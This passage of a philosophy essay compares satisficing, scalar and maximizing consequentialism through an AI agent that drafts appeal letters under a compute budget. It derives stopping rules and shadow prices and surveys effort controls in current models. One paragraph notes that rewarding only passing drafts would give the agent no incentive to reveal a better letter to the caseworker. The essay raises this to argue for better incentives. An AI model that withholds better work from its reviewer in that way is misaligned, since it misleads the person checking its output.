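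Norcross thinks the line between right and wrong is arbitrary even when it is drawn at the best available act, not only when satisficers draw it lower. A maximizer might compare the best act with the winner of a race. We care a great deal about the difference between first and second place, even if it is a fraction of a second, and hardly at all about the difference between seventh and eighth. Norcross replies that we also give medals to the top three, and could just as easily honour all three equally, since these are conventions about races. Slote had already criticized maximizing by comparing it with a theory that has the same structure in reverse, on which only the very worst option is wrong.

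The top of the scale differs from points such as 10 percent of income or 90 percent of the best outcome because the ranking itself determines which option is best. But a natural boundary can matter little, as another of Norcross's examples shows. Two powerful gods are each about to toss a coin. Bart will create a world worth either +1 or −1, and Lisa a world worth either +1 or +1 billion. You have time to persuade only one of them to choose the better world. It is clearly more important to talk to Lisa, even though only Bart's choice crosses zero, the natural boundary between good worlds and bad ones.

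McElwee defends satisficing by arguing that critics confuse an arbitrary line with a vague one. A moderately affluent person who gives away half her income clearly does enough, and one who gives a pittance clearly doesn't. We shouldn't expect to find an exact point between them at which a gift becomes enough. We still call people bald even though we can't say exactly how many hairs they must lose. This is a good reply to anyone who demands an exact figure, but the satisficer must still explain what the vague line marks. Calling a man bald at least marks that he has less hair than other people, but the scale of better and worse already records how much good each donor does.

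### Two donors

Norcross's second argument weighs getting someone to do his duty against raising more money. Suppose that Smith and Jones must each give at least $10,000. Smith is wavering between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. You can persuade only one of them to give the larger sum. If you persuade Smith, he does his duty and the charity gains $1,000. If you persuade Jones, he still falls short, but the charity gains $1,001, so a utilitarian should persuade Jones. Chappell gives a similar example with smaller sums, in which a consequentialist should prefer another $500 from Joe to another $499 from Jane, even if Jane's extra gift would bring her up to the required amount.

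An agent that aims at a threshold can make the mistake that Norcross warns against. Suppose the charity counts an appeal letter as adequate if it gives the claimant at least a 60 percent chance of winning, and the agent has enough tokens left to improve only one of two drafts. Both claimants would gain equally from winning.

| Draft | Chance now | Chance after more work | Gain | Becomes adequate? |
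|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claimant's | 58% | 60% | 2 points | Yes |
| Second claimant's | 30% | 50% | 20 points | No |

The agent will work on the first draft if the charity tells it to produce as many adequate letters as possible. If the charity instead tells it to do as much good as possible, it will work on the second, and the claimants will be better off by 18 points in total.

So a consequentialist shouldn't give any extra weight to crossing the line, but it may not follow that the line doesn't exist. In *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, Lawlor (2009) objected that Norcross hadn't shown that an absolute property can't come from a gradable one, or that every threshold must be arbitrary. In a long-jump competition, for example, a jumper either wins or doesn't, even though distance is a matter of degree. Lawlor also replied that the donor case is evidence of the consequentialist's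 attitude to permissibility, not of anything about permissibility itself.

Gerald Lang argued in 2013 that the donor argument would also undermine Norcross's own view. In his version, which McElwee retells, you can persuade Smith to go from giving 9 percent to 10, or Jones to go from 10 to 11. The first change would make the two men's gifts equally good, and the second would leave Jones's better than Smith's. A utilitarian has no preference between these results, so by Norcross's reasoning it shouldn't matter whether one act is better than another, yet Norcross thinks it does. But Lang's example compares two people's acts, while Norcross's basic facts compare the options open to one person, such as Smith giving 9 percent or 10. A utilitarian persuader cares a great deal about those comparisons, and has no preference only because the two improvements are the same size.

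Shelly Kagan raised a different doubt, that the rightness of Smith's act should perhaps matter to Smith even if it gives nobody else a reason to persuade him. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, answers with an example from his book. You wake with a hangover and remember that you faced two decisions yesterday. In one, your best option was B, which was 10 units of happiness better than A. In the other, D was 11 units better than C, but a third option, which you had already ruled out, was better still. A friend talked you into the better choice in only one of the decisions, and you can't remember which. As a utilitarian, you should hope your friend talked you into D, even though that would mean you did the right thing in neither decision.

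Kagan thinks that calling an act required still gives us important information, because it means that the reasons for the act are decisive and that a person who conforms perfectly to morality would do it. Norcross asks what perfect conformity could be, other than acting on the strongest reasons. If it is nothing more than that, the ranking of acts already contains this information.

### Guidance without orders

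When Slote introduced the scalar view, he considered the objection that it is useless to someone who wants to know what to do, because it never calls an act right or wrong. He noted that ordinary theories also leave us to choose when several acts are permissible. A ranking of acts from better to worse can give plenty of guidance to someone who always prefers the morally better option. It can't guide someone who wants to do only the least that morality requires, but Slote suggested that the fault may lie with that person's motives.

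Sinhababu argues that graded advice is often better than a verdict. Aaron asks Mohua how to get to the airport. She replies that the subway is best, a cab is fine, walking is a bad idea and stealing a car is a terrible one. If she could only approve one option and reject the rest, she would have to put taking a cab in the same category as stealing a car. McElwee, who rejects the scalar view, agrees with Sinhababu here. He compares the theory with a consumer magazine, which is more useful if it ranks all the cars, because many readers can't afford the best one.

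An AI agent needs the lower part of the ranking for the same reason. If the best letter depends on a medical report that the hospital hasn't released, the agent has to know which of the remaining letters ranks next, and it can compare them without being told which are right.

### Calling something wrong

McElwee thinks the main problem is instead that merely ranking acts doesn't tell us when guilt and blame are warranted. Obligations have a force that recommendations lack, which McElwee traces to these reactions. When we say that someone must not leave a child to drown in a pond, we mean more than that saving the child is much the better option. A person who briefly considers walking away feels a barrier, and anyone who did walk away would deserve other people's anger.

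Norcross had considered a link between wrongness and blame in 2006 and rejected it. He argued that, for a utilitarian, blaming is an act like any other, and we should do it when it has good results. But punishing an innocent person might sometimes be useful. In his example, Agnes has always done as much good as she could. Making a scapegoat of her might do slightly more good than leaving her alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done something wrong.

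McElwee and Chappell reply that this shows only that deserving blame is different from being a useful target for it. Chappell compares blame with fear. Showing fear to a growling dog may be unwise even though the dog is frightening. Similarly, a consequentialist can judge acts of blaming by their results and still hold that some people deserve blame and others, like Agnes, don't.

Norcross still distrusts judgments about which feelings are fitting, because religions, rulers and corporations have so much influence over our moral emotions. In 2025, he suggested basing an account of blame on ideas that consequentialists already accept. On this account, we would identify traits such as callousness, which conflict with equal concern for everyone's suffering, and call the acts that typically come from them "wrong" if doing so does enough good. He also argues that the scalar view still lets him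 condemn acts, because to say that a choice was vastly worse than an easy alternative is already to condemn it.

His critics are right that Agnes's innocence doesn't depend on what punishing her would achieve. But their reply makes wrongness depend on what an act shows about the person who does it. On that view, a satisficer's line between permissible and wrong acts has a meaning when she is judging people, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a system that may have no attitudes towards the people it helps.

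### Whether the scalar view asks for less

Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, argues that the scalar view doesn't escape the demandingness objection, even though a theory with no demands can't demand too much. He considers a burdensome law that everybody agrees is useless and nobody enforces. Its requirements are severe, but they hardly seem worrying, since nobody has much reason to obey them. Case concludes that a demanding morality troubles us because it gives us most reason, all things considered, to make great sacrifices.

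By this measure, removing the word "required" changes nothing. Norcross says the badness of an outcome gives us as much reason to avoid producing it as the wrongness of producing it would. A scalar consequentialist can therefore explain why we have decisive reason not to murder for profit. But if giving all our spare income to famine relief matters as much as not murdering for profit, we also have decisive reason to give it.

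Case makes the same point about satisficing. Sally is choosing between two birthday presents for Susan. They cost the same, and Sally has no duty to buy either, but one will give Susan 25 more units of pleasure than the other. Satisficers and scalar consequentialists agree that the more pleasing present is better by exactly that amount, and Case sees nothing in either theory that gives Sally less reason to choose it than maximizing consequentialism does.

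One could avoid Case's conclusion by denying that moral reasons always outweigh a person's other reasons. Norcross leaves that question open, since he thinks a moral theory can't settle how much each of us should care about morality compared with our own interests. But Case points out that a maximizer could say the same. Tucker's satisficer can avoid the conclusion another way, because on his proposal the extra good above the threshold makes the better present a fitting choice but not a required one. Case allows that such additions could make a theory less demanding, but they have to come from outside the scalar or satisficing view.

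Assuming the advice agent has nothing to lose, it has no interests of its own to weigh against the woman's, so it can't use the first way out. Its choice between the two finished letters is very similar to Sally's choice of present. Giving up the maximizer's line doesn't weaken its reason to send the better letter.

### What "right" means in a conversation

Norcross thinks people can keep using the word "right". He proposes a contextualist account, on which the word refers to different standards in different conversations, much as "here" refers to different places. On this account, an act is right if it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative, and the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate.

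Suppose someone rescues seven people from a burning building, and could have saved up to ten at increasing risk to herself. Two friends agree about how much better each further rescue would have been, but one thinks seven was as many as anyone could reasonably expect, while the other expects all ten. Norcross compares them with two people who disagree about whether LeBron James is tall for a professional basketball player because they expect different minimum heights in the league. He sees no need to settle whose expectation is correct, since a speaker can mean something true even if the listener takes her to mean something false.

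Sinhababu compares a shift in our judgments about what is right to the way a seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in Manhattan. Toby gives 40 percent of his income to charity, which seems right when we think of how little most people give. But if we picture him choosing between 40 and 50 percent, with only some minor comforts at stake, we may be tempted to say that 50 is the right amount.

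McElwee doesn't think ordinary morality works like this, since most people would say that both gifts are permissible and the larger one is better, whichever options they have in mind. He also worries that people could lower their own standard by ignoring better options. Norcross accepts that the standard can be very low. Among followers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, it might be true to say "it's permissible for us to go on talking" while children drown nearby. He adds that it would still be far better, in every context, to save the children, and better if the group used "permissible" more strictly. McElwee would tell them that their claim was false.

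If Norcross is right, "good enough" may vary in the same way. A caseworker with a hundred letters to check could call a draft "good enough" while a barrister preparing a single appeal calls it "not good enough", without the two disagreeing about its quality. An agent told to write a good-enough letter would then have to guess whose standard to use.

### Chappell's three questions

Chappell thinks that the three kinds of consequentialist are answering different questions. He calls his own view deontic pluralism, because it allows several senses of "ought" and "right" ("deontic" means concerned with duty). On this view, scalar consequentialists are right that the strength of our reasons varies with the amount of good at stake, and maximizers are right that we have most reason to do whatever is best. Satisficers are right about what we must do to avoid deserving blame, because a person can show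 adequate concern for others without doing all the good she can.

These answers don't conflict, and Chappell sees a use for each. The best option gives us something to aim at. Since we often miss it, we also need a level of basic decency that we are determined not to fall below. We hold other people to that lower standard too. We blame a man who ignores a drowning child, but we don't usually ask our friends how much they gave to charity.

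Tying the line to blame also lets Chappell answer an old objection. If a satisficer lets you keep several thousand dollars instead of saving a distant life, it seems she must also let you kill someone for the same sum. Chappell replies that a killer is normally vividly aware of his victim, whereas someone who doesn't donate may not be thinking of anybody in particular. Ignoring a need in plain view shows less concern for others, so it deserves more blame. The pond fits this explanation, because the child is in plain view and we judge the bystander almost as harshly as a killer.

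But Chappell's view gives up the position that Slote first defended, that a person could knowingly take the lesser good without going against her reasons. Chappell sides with Pettit about reasons, encouraging consequentialists to hold that we always have most reason to do what is best, so that doing less is a kind of mistake even when nobody deserves blame for it. Chappell keeps "good enough" as a standard for judging people, based on how much effort we can expect of them.

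It is doubtful that the third question applies to the advice agent. If the agent has no will that could show too little concern, only the first two questions remain, and both favour the second letter. If it does have such a will, sending the first letter would show a lack of concern for the woman, because the agent has read both letters, knows the second is better and could send it with no more effort. The agent would then fail the satisficer's test as well.

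### Passing or returning a draft

The charity can therefore guide the agent without specifying how much good an act must do to be right. It can ask the agent to put its tokens to their most valuable use, and the limited supply of tokens can then determine when the agent should stop.

A person who checks the agent's work does need a line between acceptable and unacceptable. For example, a caseworker who reads each draft before it goes to the tribunal has to either release it or return it, even though its quality is a matter of degree. Norcross allows for such lines. He thinks it may be useful for people to treat right and wrong as all-or-nothing in everyday decisions, and that we should compare different ways of drawing the line by their results.

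The charity should choose the caseworker's pass mark in the same way. The best mark depends on how many drafts she has to read, how much returned drafts usually improve and how close the deadlines are. If a second caseworker joins her, the charity may be able to raise the mark from 60 percent to 65, even though the claimants need their benefits no more than before. We should expect an administrative line to move with staffing, but it would be odd if hiring a colleague changed the point at which help became morally adequate.

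Some faults, such as a wrong deadline, should stop a letter on any day. The ranking explains why, since the mistake can make the claimant lose her whole appeal and takes a minute to correct. A manager who knew that letters were going out with wrong deadlines and didn't care would deserve blame. McElwee and Chappell's moral line is clearly useful for judging his indifference, but it doesn't make the pass mark a measure of what claimants are owed.

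The pass mark also doesn't permit the agent to send the weaker of its two letters. A caseworker who sees only that letter may reasonably release it, because it reaches 60 percent and she doesn't know, as the agent does, that a better one exists. If the charity rewards the agent only for drafts that pass, the agent has no incentive to show her the better one. The charity should therefore reward the agent for the quality of the letter and let the caseworker apply the pass mark.

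## How a finite budget yields a stopping rule

Even if the charity tells the agent to put its tokens to their most valuable use, the agent has to decide when to stop working on one letter and start the next. A maximizer that takes its use of computation into account should keep working on a letter as long as it expects this to do more good than using the same tokens elsewhere. This rule often looks like satisficing, because it lets the agent accept a letter that isn't the best it could have written.

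### A limit, a price and a queue

A finite compute budget limits which options an agent can reach. Searching among those options also uses up compute, and compute used to help one person is not available to help another. Only these last two effects give the advice agent a reason to stop early.

Suppose writing the ideal appeal letter would require reading twenty years of tribunal decisions, which would take three million tokens. The agent has two million tokens a day, so it can't send that letter today, and maximizing consequentialism doesn't require it to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the underlying principle, "ought implies can", which holds that an agent's limitations constrain what it ought to do.

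A budget limit gives an agent no reason to stop before reaching it. Suppose the agent may write up to five drafts, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and the tokens have no other use. A maximizer writes all five and sends the best, which is worth about 83 on average. An agent that stops at the first draft worth 60 or more, because it considers 60 good enough, averages about 78, and the tokens it saves go unused.

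Options that disappear are an exception, like the bids in Simon's house-seller example. If the seller will receive exactly three bids, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, she should accept a first bid above 62.5 or a second above 50, even if waiting costs her nothing, because she can't go back to a bid she has refused. The advice agent keeps its drafts, so it never has to settle for one to avoid losing it.

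When tokens could be used elsewhere, each further draft has to add more value than those tokens would add there. This gives the agent a reason to stop before it reaches its limit. When other people are waiting, the agent can't judge what the tokens are worth elsewhere by looking at the appeal alone.

### The value of one more computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the mathematics of this choice to the 1960s. Howard worked out how much a piece of information is worth to a decision-maker. Matheson applied the idea to computation, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control how a chess program searches for a move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a general theory, rational metareasoning, in which an agent chooses its computations the same way it chooses its other actions.

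Suppose the agent has several options and estimates that option i is worth μᵢ. If it stops now, it takes the option with the highest estimate. A further computation may change the estimates and so change the choice. In the simplest case, where the agent will act straight afterwards, the value of the computation is

E[highest μᵢ after the computation] − highest μᵢ now − cost of the computation,

where E stands for the expected value. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, define the value of computation in much the same way, as the change an agent expects in its overall position once it has counted both the benefit of a better decision and the cost of reaching it. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the theory to language models, with a simple stopping rule: when no computation has a positive value, stop thinking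 and act.

Suppose the woman can appeal on the ground that the assessor misread the rules, which gives her a 60 percent chance of winning, or on the ground that her condition has worsened, which gives her 48 percent. The agent hasn't yet read a long hospital report. There is a 20 percent chance that the report strongly supports the second ground and raises its chance to 80 percent. Otherwise the second ground falls to 40 percent, and the agent will use the first. Reading the report raises her expected chance from 60 percent to 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64 percent. If both people would benefit equally from winning, the agent should read the report when the same tokens could add three points to another claimant's chance, but not when they could add five.

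A computation that can't change the choice has no value in this sense, however much the agent learns from it. If the agent works out that the first ground gives her 62 percent rather than 60, it will still write the same letter as long as the second ground remains at 48. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) examines exactly when gaining information and improving a decision coincide.

The simple formula can also make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the second ground needs both the hospital report and a statement from the woman's doctor. Together they might lift it to 80 percent, but neither alone could lift it above 60, so reading either one appears worthless. Hay and colleagues note that an agent that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop early for this reason. They also proved that such an agent never continues when the best policy is to stop. The full definition, which *Learning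 to select computations* (2017) attributes to Russell and Wefald, therefore values a computation by the improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the compute used.

If each computation costs c and the agent performs N of them, the value of its whole policy is

E[highest μᵢ when it stops − cN].

The agent maximizes this quantity by choosing when to stop. When it does stop, it still takes the highest-valued option it has found.

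Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If knowing everything relevant would improve the woman's chance by ten points, and c is equivalent to half a point per computation, the best policy performs no more than twenty computations on average.

In a particular case, though, it may be right to use more tokens on a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues describe an agent that tests an uncertain option by simulating it repeatedly. If the simulated successes and failures keep balancing out, the agent returns to the position it started from, and the next simulation is as useful as the first was. The agent has already used the earlier tokens, so they are no reason to stop.

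### When to accept a draft

Drafting a letter several times is like searching for a good offer. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes Pandora facing several closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. She opens them one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies her problem to language models by treating each new answer as another box.

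Suppose again that each draft is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, regardless of the earlier drafts, and that each now costs c. Let r be the value of the best draft so far. The next draft has a (100 − r)/100 chance of being better, and if it is better, it beats the old one by (100 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives an expected gain of (100 − r)²/200. The agent should therefore accept a draft once its value reaches the level r at which

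(100 − r)²/200 = c.

If a draft uses compute worth 2, the acceptance level is 80. If the compute is worth 0.5, the level is 90. If it is worth nothing, the level is 100, so only a perfect draft would end the search before the tokens ran out. If it is worth more than 50, the agent shouldn't write any drafts, since the first is worth only 50 on average.

UCLA's *Applications. Markov Models* derives the same rule for selling a house when each new bid costs the seller something. The derivation also shows that the acceptance level equals the net value a searcher can expect from the whole search. With c at 2, the drafts that the agent accepts are worth 90 on average, and the five attempts it needs on average reduce that by 10, so the net value is 80. It makes sense to reject a draft worth 79 because starting again is worth 80. This is still true after ten poor drafts, so the agent shouldn't lower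 its standards because of them.

The table compares several possible acceptance levels.

| Acceptance level | Average value of the accepted draft | Average number of drafts | Net value if a draft costs 2 | Net value if a draft costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 2 | 71 | 74 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 80 | 87.5 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 75 | 90 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 20 | 57.5 | 87.5 |

When each draft uses 2 units of the budget, an agent that insists on letters scoring at least 95 does less good than one that accepts any letter scoring 50 or more. Its letters are excellent, but each one uses so many tokens that it can send too few of them.

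The right level also depends on how good a further draft might be. Suppose the woman's appeal is routine and every draft will be worth between 55 and 65. With c still at 2, the agent should accept anything above about 59, including a 62. In the earlier case, where drafts could be worth up to 100, the agent should have rejected a 62 because a further draft could have been much better.

Weitzman's example shows how an untried alternative can make an otherwise adequate result inadequate. An organization looking for a cheaper way to make a product can research one or both of two technologies, but will use only one. Researching the first costs 15 and will reveal a saving of either 55 or 100. Researching the second costs 20, takes longer, and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a saving of 240; otherwise it will reveal no saving. The organization should stop if the first technology turns out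 to save 100, but go on to the second if it saves only 55, because continuing is then worth 56 after accounting for the costs and the delay.

No single score can serve as the acceptance level for every request. The model that scored answers for Kalayci and colleagues used very different ranges for different prompts, so their algorithm learned a stopping level for each prompt as the scores came in. It matched the quality of the usual method, which generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the best, with 15 to 35 percent fewer answers on average. *BEACON* (2025) applies the same theory of search to language models and also concludes that the acceptance level should be higher when exceptionally good results are more likely.

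The acceptance level determines when an agent should stop searching, but not which draft it should send. Suppose each draft costs 0.5, so the level is 90. The agent writes a letter that scores 82, continues because that is below 90, and then writes one that scores 95. Before it sends either, a rush of new claimants raises the cost of a draft to 2, and the level falls to 80. Both letters now exceed the level, but the agent should still send the 95. The higher cost is a reason not to write a third letter, but the agent can choose between the two it has without writing another.

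### Dividing tokens between two people

So far we have assumed a value for the good lost by spending tokens on a draft. When people are competing for the same tokens, the agent can work out this value from the good the tokens would do for each of them.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 units of computation to split between two requests. Spending x units on the first does 30√x units of good, and spending y units on the second does 40√y. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since quadrupling the computation spent on a request only doubles the good it does.

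To find the best division, we compare what one more unit would add to each request. The rates of increase are 15/√x for the first and 20/√y for the second. If these differ, the agent can do more good by moving computation to the request with the higher rate. It can't improve the division any further once the rates are equal, which happens when x is 36 and y is 64:

15/√36 = 20/√64 = 2.5.

The first request then yields 180 units of good and the second 320, for a total of 500. The common rate, 2.5, is the shadow price of computation. With one more unit of computation, the agent could do about 2.5 more units of good on either request.

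Now suppose the charity asks for a good-enough result of 200 on each request, and the agent stops once it gets there. The first request takes about 44 units of its budget and the second takes 25. The agent has done 400 units of good with about 69 units of budget, and the other 31 are unused. Dividing the same 69 units in the best way would have done about 417 units of good. So the threshold wastes part of the budget and also leads the agent to divide the rest badly.

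An even split of the 100 units would have done 495 units of good, only five fewer than the best division, so a simple rule can do well. The even split does well here because it uses the whole budget and the two requests benefit from computation in similar ways.

The same principle applies to any number of requests. If fᵢ(xᵢ) is the good done by spending xᵢ on request i, then in the best division fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every request that receives anything, where λ is the shadow price. *ZEBRA* (2026) uses this rule to divide a budget among the stages of a task that several AI agents share. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for systems that can choose only among a few fixed amounts, such as one, two, four, eight or sixteen attempts at a maths problem. Each problem gets the amount that maximizes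 expected accuracy minus λ times the compute used. The method adjusts λ until total compute matches the budget, and if λ is zero, every problem gets the maximum.

The principled stopping line is therefore a common marginal return, not a common level of outcome. In the example, the agent stops at 180 for one person and at 320 for the other. It doesn't stop because 180 is enough for the first person, but because another unit would do at least as much good for the second. (A charity that gives more weight to people who are worse off can build that into the values and do the same calculation.)

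The line also moves with the budget. The table below adds a third person, whose letter the agent can redraft as in the search example. Each draft takes 0.8 units, too little to affect the shadow price much, and its value is measured on the same scale as the good done for the other two people.

| Budget | Units for each request | Good done | Shadow price | Cost of a draft | Acceptance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
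| 100 | 36 and 64 | 180 and 320 | 2.5 | 2 | 80 |
| 400 | 144 and 256 | 360 and 640 | 1.25 | 1 | 86 |
| 1,600 | 576 and 1,024 | 720 and 1,280 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 90 |

With sixteen times the budget, the agent should keep writing drafts until one scores at least 90, instead of accepting an 80. The third person's needs haven't changed, but the agent can write more drafts because the tokens would now do less for the other two.

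Some requests should get no computation, because a small amount achieves nothing. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model working on maths problems gains almost no accuracy until it has enough tokens to reach an answer. Accuracy then rises sharply and levels off. When accuracy follows this pattern, the system has to check whether the total benefit of a request justifies the total computation, as well as comparing rates of increase. If it doesn't, the system should leave the request alone, which Wan and colleagues call "rational abandonment".

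Suppose helping a third person does no good until the agent has spent 60 units of its budget, and then does 100 units of good. If the budget is 100, spending 60 on the third person would reduce the good done for the first two from 500 to about 316, so the agent should not help the third. If the budget is 400, it would reduce that good only from 1,000 to about 922, so the agent should help.

Wan and colleagues tested their method on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Dividing tokens carefully among the problems helped most when tokens were scarce. With an average budget of 256 tokens per problem, their method answered 14.6 percent correctly, compared with 3 percent when every problem received an equal allowance. At 2,048 tokens per problem, the figures were 22.8 and 21.6 percent.

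Abandoning a maths problem harms nobody, but a claimant who gets no help may lose her income, so a charity may well want to think harder about her case. But requiring an adequate answer for everyone doesn't increase the number of tokens available, and a satisficer who can't help everybody also has to choose whom to help.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) already faces this kind of choice when it assesses new treatments for the National Health Service, which has to cut something else to pay for them. According to the University of York's *Health Opportunity Costs*, the threshold in these assessments represents the health that other patients lose through those cuts. It is a price for health, not a level of health that counts as good enough for a patient. A cheap treatment that helps a little can pass, while an expensive one that helps a great deal can fail because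 the same money would help other patients more.

A threshold of this sort works only if someone estimates the opportunity cost correctly. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* reports that NICE originally based its range of £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life on its past decisions, not on evidence of what other patients would lose. The paper also criticizes NICE for keeping the range after such evidence became available.

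### Where the satisficer still disagrees

A satisficer and a maximizer who accounts for the budget will often stop at the same letter. They can still disagree when the agent already has a better option, when it has computation left over, or when someone has set the good-enough level badly.

| Situation | Satisficer | Budget-counting maximizer | What compute can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds an 82 and a 95, and 80 is good enough | May send either | Must send the 95 | Nothing, since sending either takes the same tokens |
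| Everyone has an adequate answer, and the remaining tokens have no other use | May stop | Must continue if more work would help | Nothing, since stopping saves nothing of value |
| The good-enough level is 50, but the best acceptance level is 80 | May stop at 50 | Must keep looking until 80 | Stopping at 80, not at 50 |

The second situation is less common than it may seem, because idle computers still cost something to use. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) divides the price of serving one more request into the direct cost of the computation, which remains even when there is spare capacity, and a scarcity charge, which applies when the system is full and one more request slows down others. On a quiet afternoon the scarcity charge disappears, but the charity may still pay for each token. A maximizer can then tell the agent to stop with most of its allowance unspent, because the charity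 can do more good with the money. If the charity has already paid for the tokens and they expire at midnight, that reason to stop disappears too.

A satisficer can set her level too high as well as too low. When each draft subtracts 2 from net value, a level of 50 yields a net value of 71 and a level of 95 yields 57.5, compared with 80 at the best level. A level that is right one day may be wrong the next, when twice as many people are waiting. She can correct it by adjusting the level to how scarce compute is, but the more accurately she does so, the less often she disagrees with the maximizer.

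The net value of 71 already accounts for the compute used on every draft, so she can't cite limited compute to argue that 71 is good enough when 80 was available. That would count the same compute twice. She could still defend 71 on other grounds, such as the difficulty of finding the best level.

In Pettit's terms, an agent has a motive for sending a draft that scores 82 if writing another would use too much compute, but not if it already has a draft that scores 95.

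### "That threshold is all I wanted"

The satisficer has a better reply. She can say that she wanted to explain why an agent may stop at an 82 when it could have gone on to write a 95, and that she never cared about agents that throw away better letters. The maximizer now agrees that the agent may stop. Because computation is limited, there is a level below the best at which it should stop. She thinks this level is a principled standard of "good enough", and that it hardly matters that the maximizer reached it by a different argument.

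Many people who work on search already describe stopping rules as satisficing. Lecture notes from Columbia University show that the best way to search is to keep going until an option passes a fixed level, and call this satisficing. The choice experiment in *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin) found that most people looked at options one after another and stopped when they reached a satisfactory one, and that their standards changed systematically with the situation. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) describes an AI agent that stops searching when the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost of computation. Grassi calls this a satisficing rule and proves that it is the best rule for the agent under certain mathematical conditions.

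Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that researchers have calculated the best aspiration levels for some problems. The satisficer can even appeal to Simon, whom they quote as later saying that the overall problem is to find the best decision "net of computational costs". Good had a similar aim, which he called type II rationality, of maximizing expected utility after counting the costs of deliberation.

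A maximizer can adopt the acceptance level as a decision procedure, and whether an agent following it is really maximizing is only a question about words. But the level doesn't give the satisficer the criterion of rightness she needs, because it comes from comparing the expected value of stopping with that of going on and always taking the better option. An 82 is acceptable when each draft uses resources worth 2 points and unacceptable when each uses resources worth 0.5, though the woman's chance is the same in both cases. Like the caseworker's pass mark, the level depends on the charity's resources, so it can't measure what claimants are owed.

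The satisficer could accept all this and define "good enough" as whatever passes the best acceptance level given the current value of the compute that searching uses, with the agent sending the best letter it has found. Her theory would then permit the same acts as the maximizer's whenever the agent searches. The rule would be sound, but she would have given up the idea that first distinguished her view, that an act can be right even when a better one is available. If she keeps that idea and also lets the agent send the letter scored 82 when it already has the one scored 95, she needs a reason unrelated to the compute that searching uses.

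The same goes for Slote's hotel manager, who stops at the first satisfactory cabin. If other guests are waiting at the desk, a maximizer may agree that she should stop there, because the time needed to read the rest of the list is worth more to them. If the lobby is empty and she has nothing else to do, she might as well give the family the best cabin on the list.

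## What extra compute buys in current AI systems

To apply the stopping rule, the charity has to know how quickly an answer improves as the agent uses more tokens. The worked examples assumed smooth curves for convenience. In real systems, the return on extra compute usually falls as the agent uses more, but how fast it falls depends heavily on the task, and for some tasks the return is close to zero from the start.

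### Caps, effort levels and cheaper models

The bluntest way to limit a model's effort is to cap its tokens. Developers using OpenAI's models can set a maximum number of tokens for each request, which covers both the answer and the hidden reasoning before it. A model that reaches the cap stops, possibly before it has written any of its answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

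Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, lists five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level influences how long the model thinks and how often it uses tools such as a search engine, but it isn't a strict budget. Even at low effort, Claude thinks about hard enough problems, though less than at higher levels. OpenAI has similar levels, and Google's *Thinking* describes similar ones for the Gemini 3 models, where they replaced an adjustable token allowance.

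*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains the different ways developers produce these levels. Software keeps Qwen3 within its budget by interrupting its reasoning. Kimi K3's developers penalized it in training whenever it exceeded a token budget for the problem, while Inkling's developers penalized every token. A penalty per token works like the shadow price, since it teaches the model to keep reasoning only while the benefit outweighs the penalty. But Inkling's developers set that penalty before anyone knew how many people would be waiting for the charity's help.

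The model also adjusts its effort within a level. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may answer a simple factual question without separate reasoning, then think at length about a multistep maths problem. For longer jobs, Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens, which should lead the model to pace itself and finish with a summary of its progress. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to complete an action that would be worse to interrupt.

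Providers also save compute by switching to another model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that when subscribers on the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. Switching can also increase compute, as in an earlier version of ChatGPT, where the fast Instant model could pass complex requests to a slower one that reasoned for longer. Developers can choose between models themselves, and OpenAI suggests GPT-6.1 Sol to those who want nearly the performance of its Astra model for less money.

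An effort level does not adjust to the number of people waiting. If the charity chooses medium, the agent may think longer about a difficult appeal than about an easy one, but it will do so whether the queue is empty or a hundred people long. The charity has to account for what the same compute could do for the others waiting, by changing the level or the budget as demand changes.

### How fast the returns fall

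Snell and colleagues gave an early estimate of the returns in 2024. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes their result, accuracy on hard reasoning tasks rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b.

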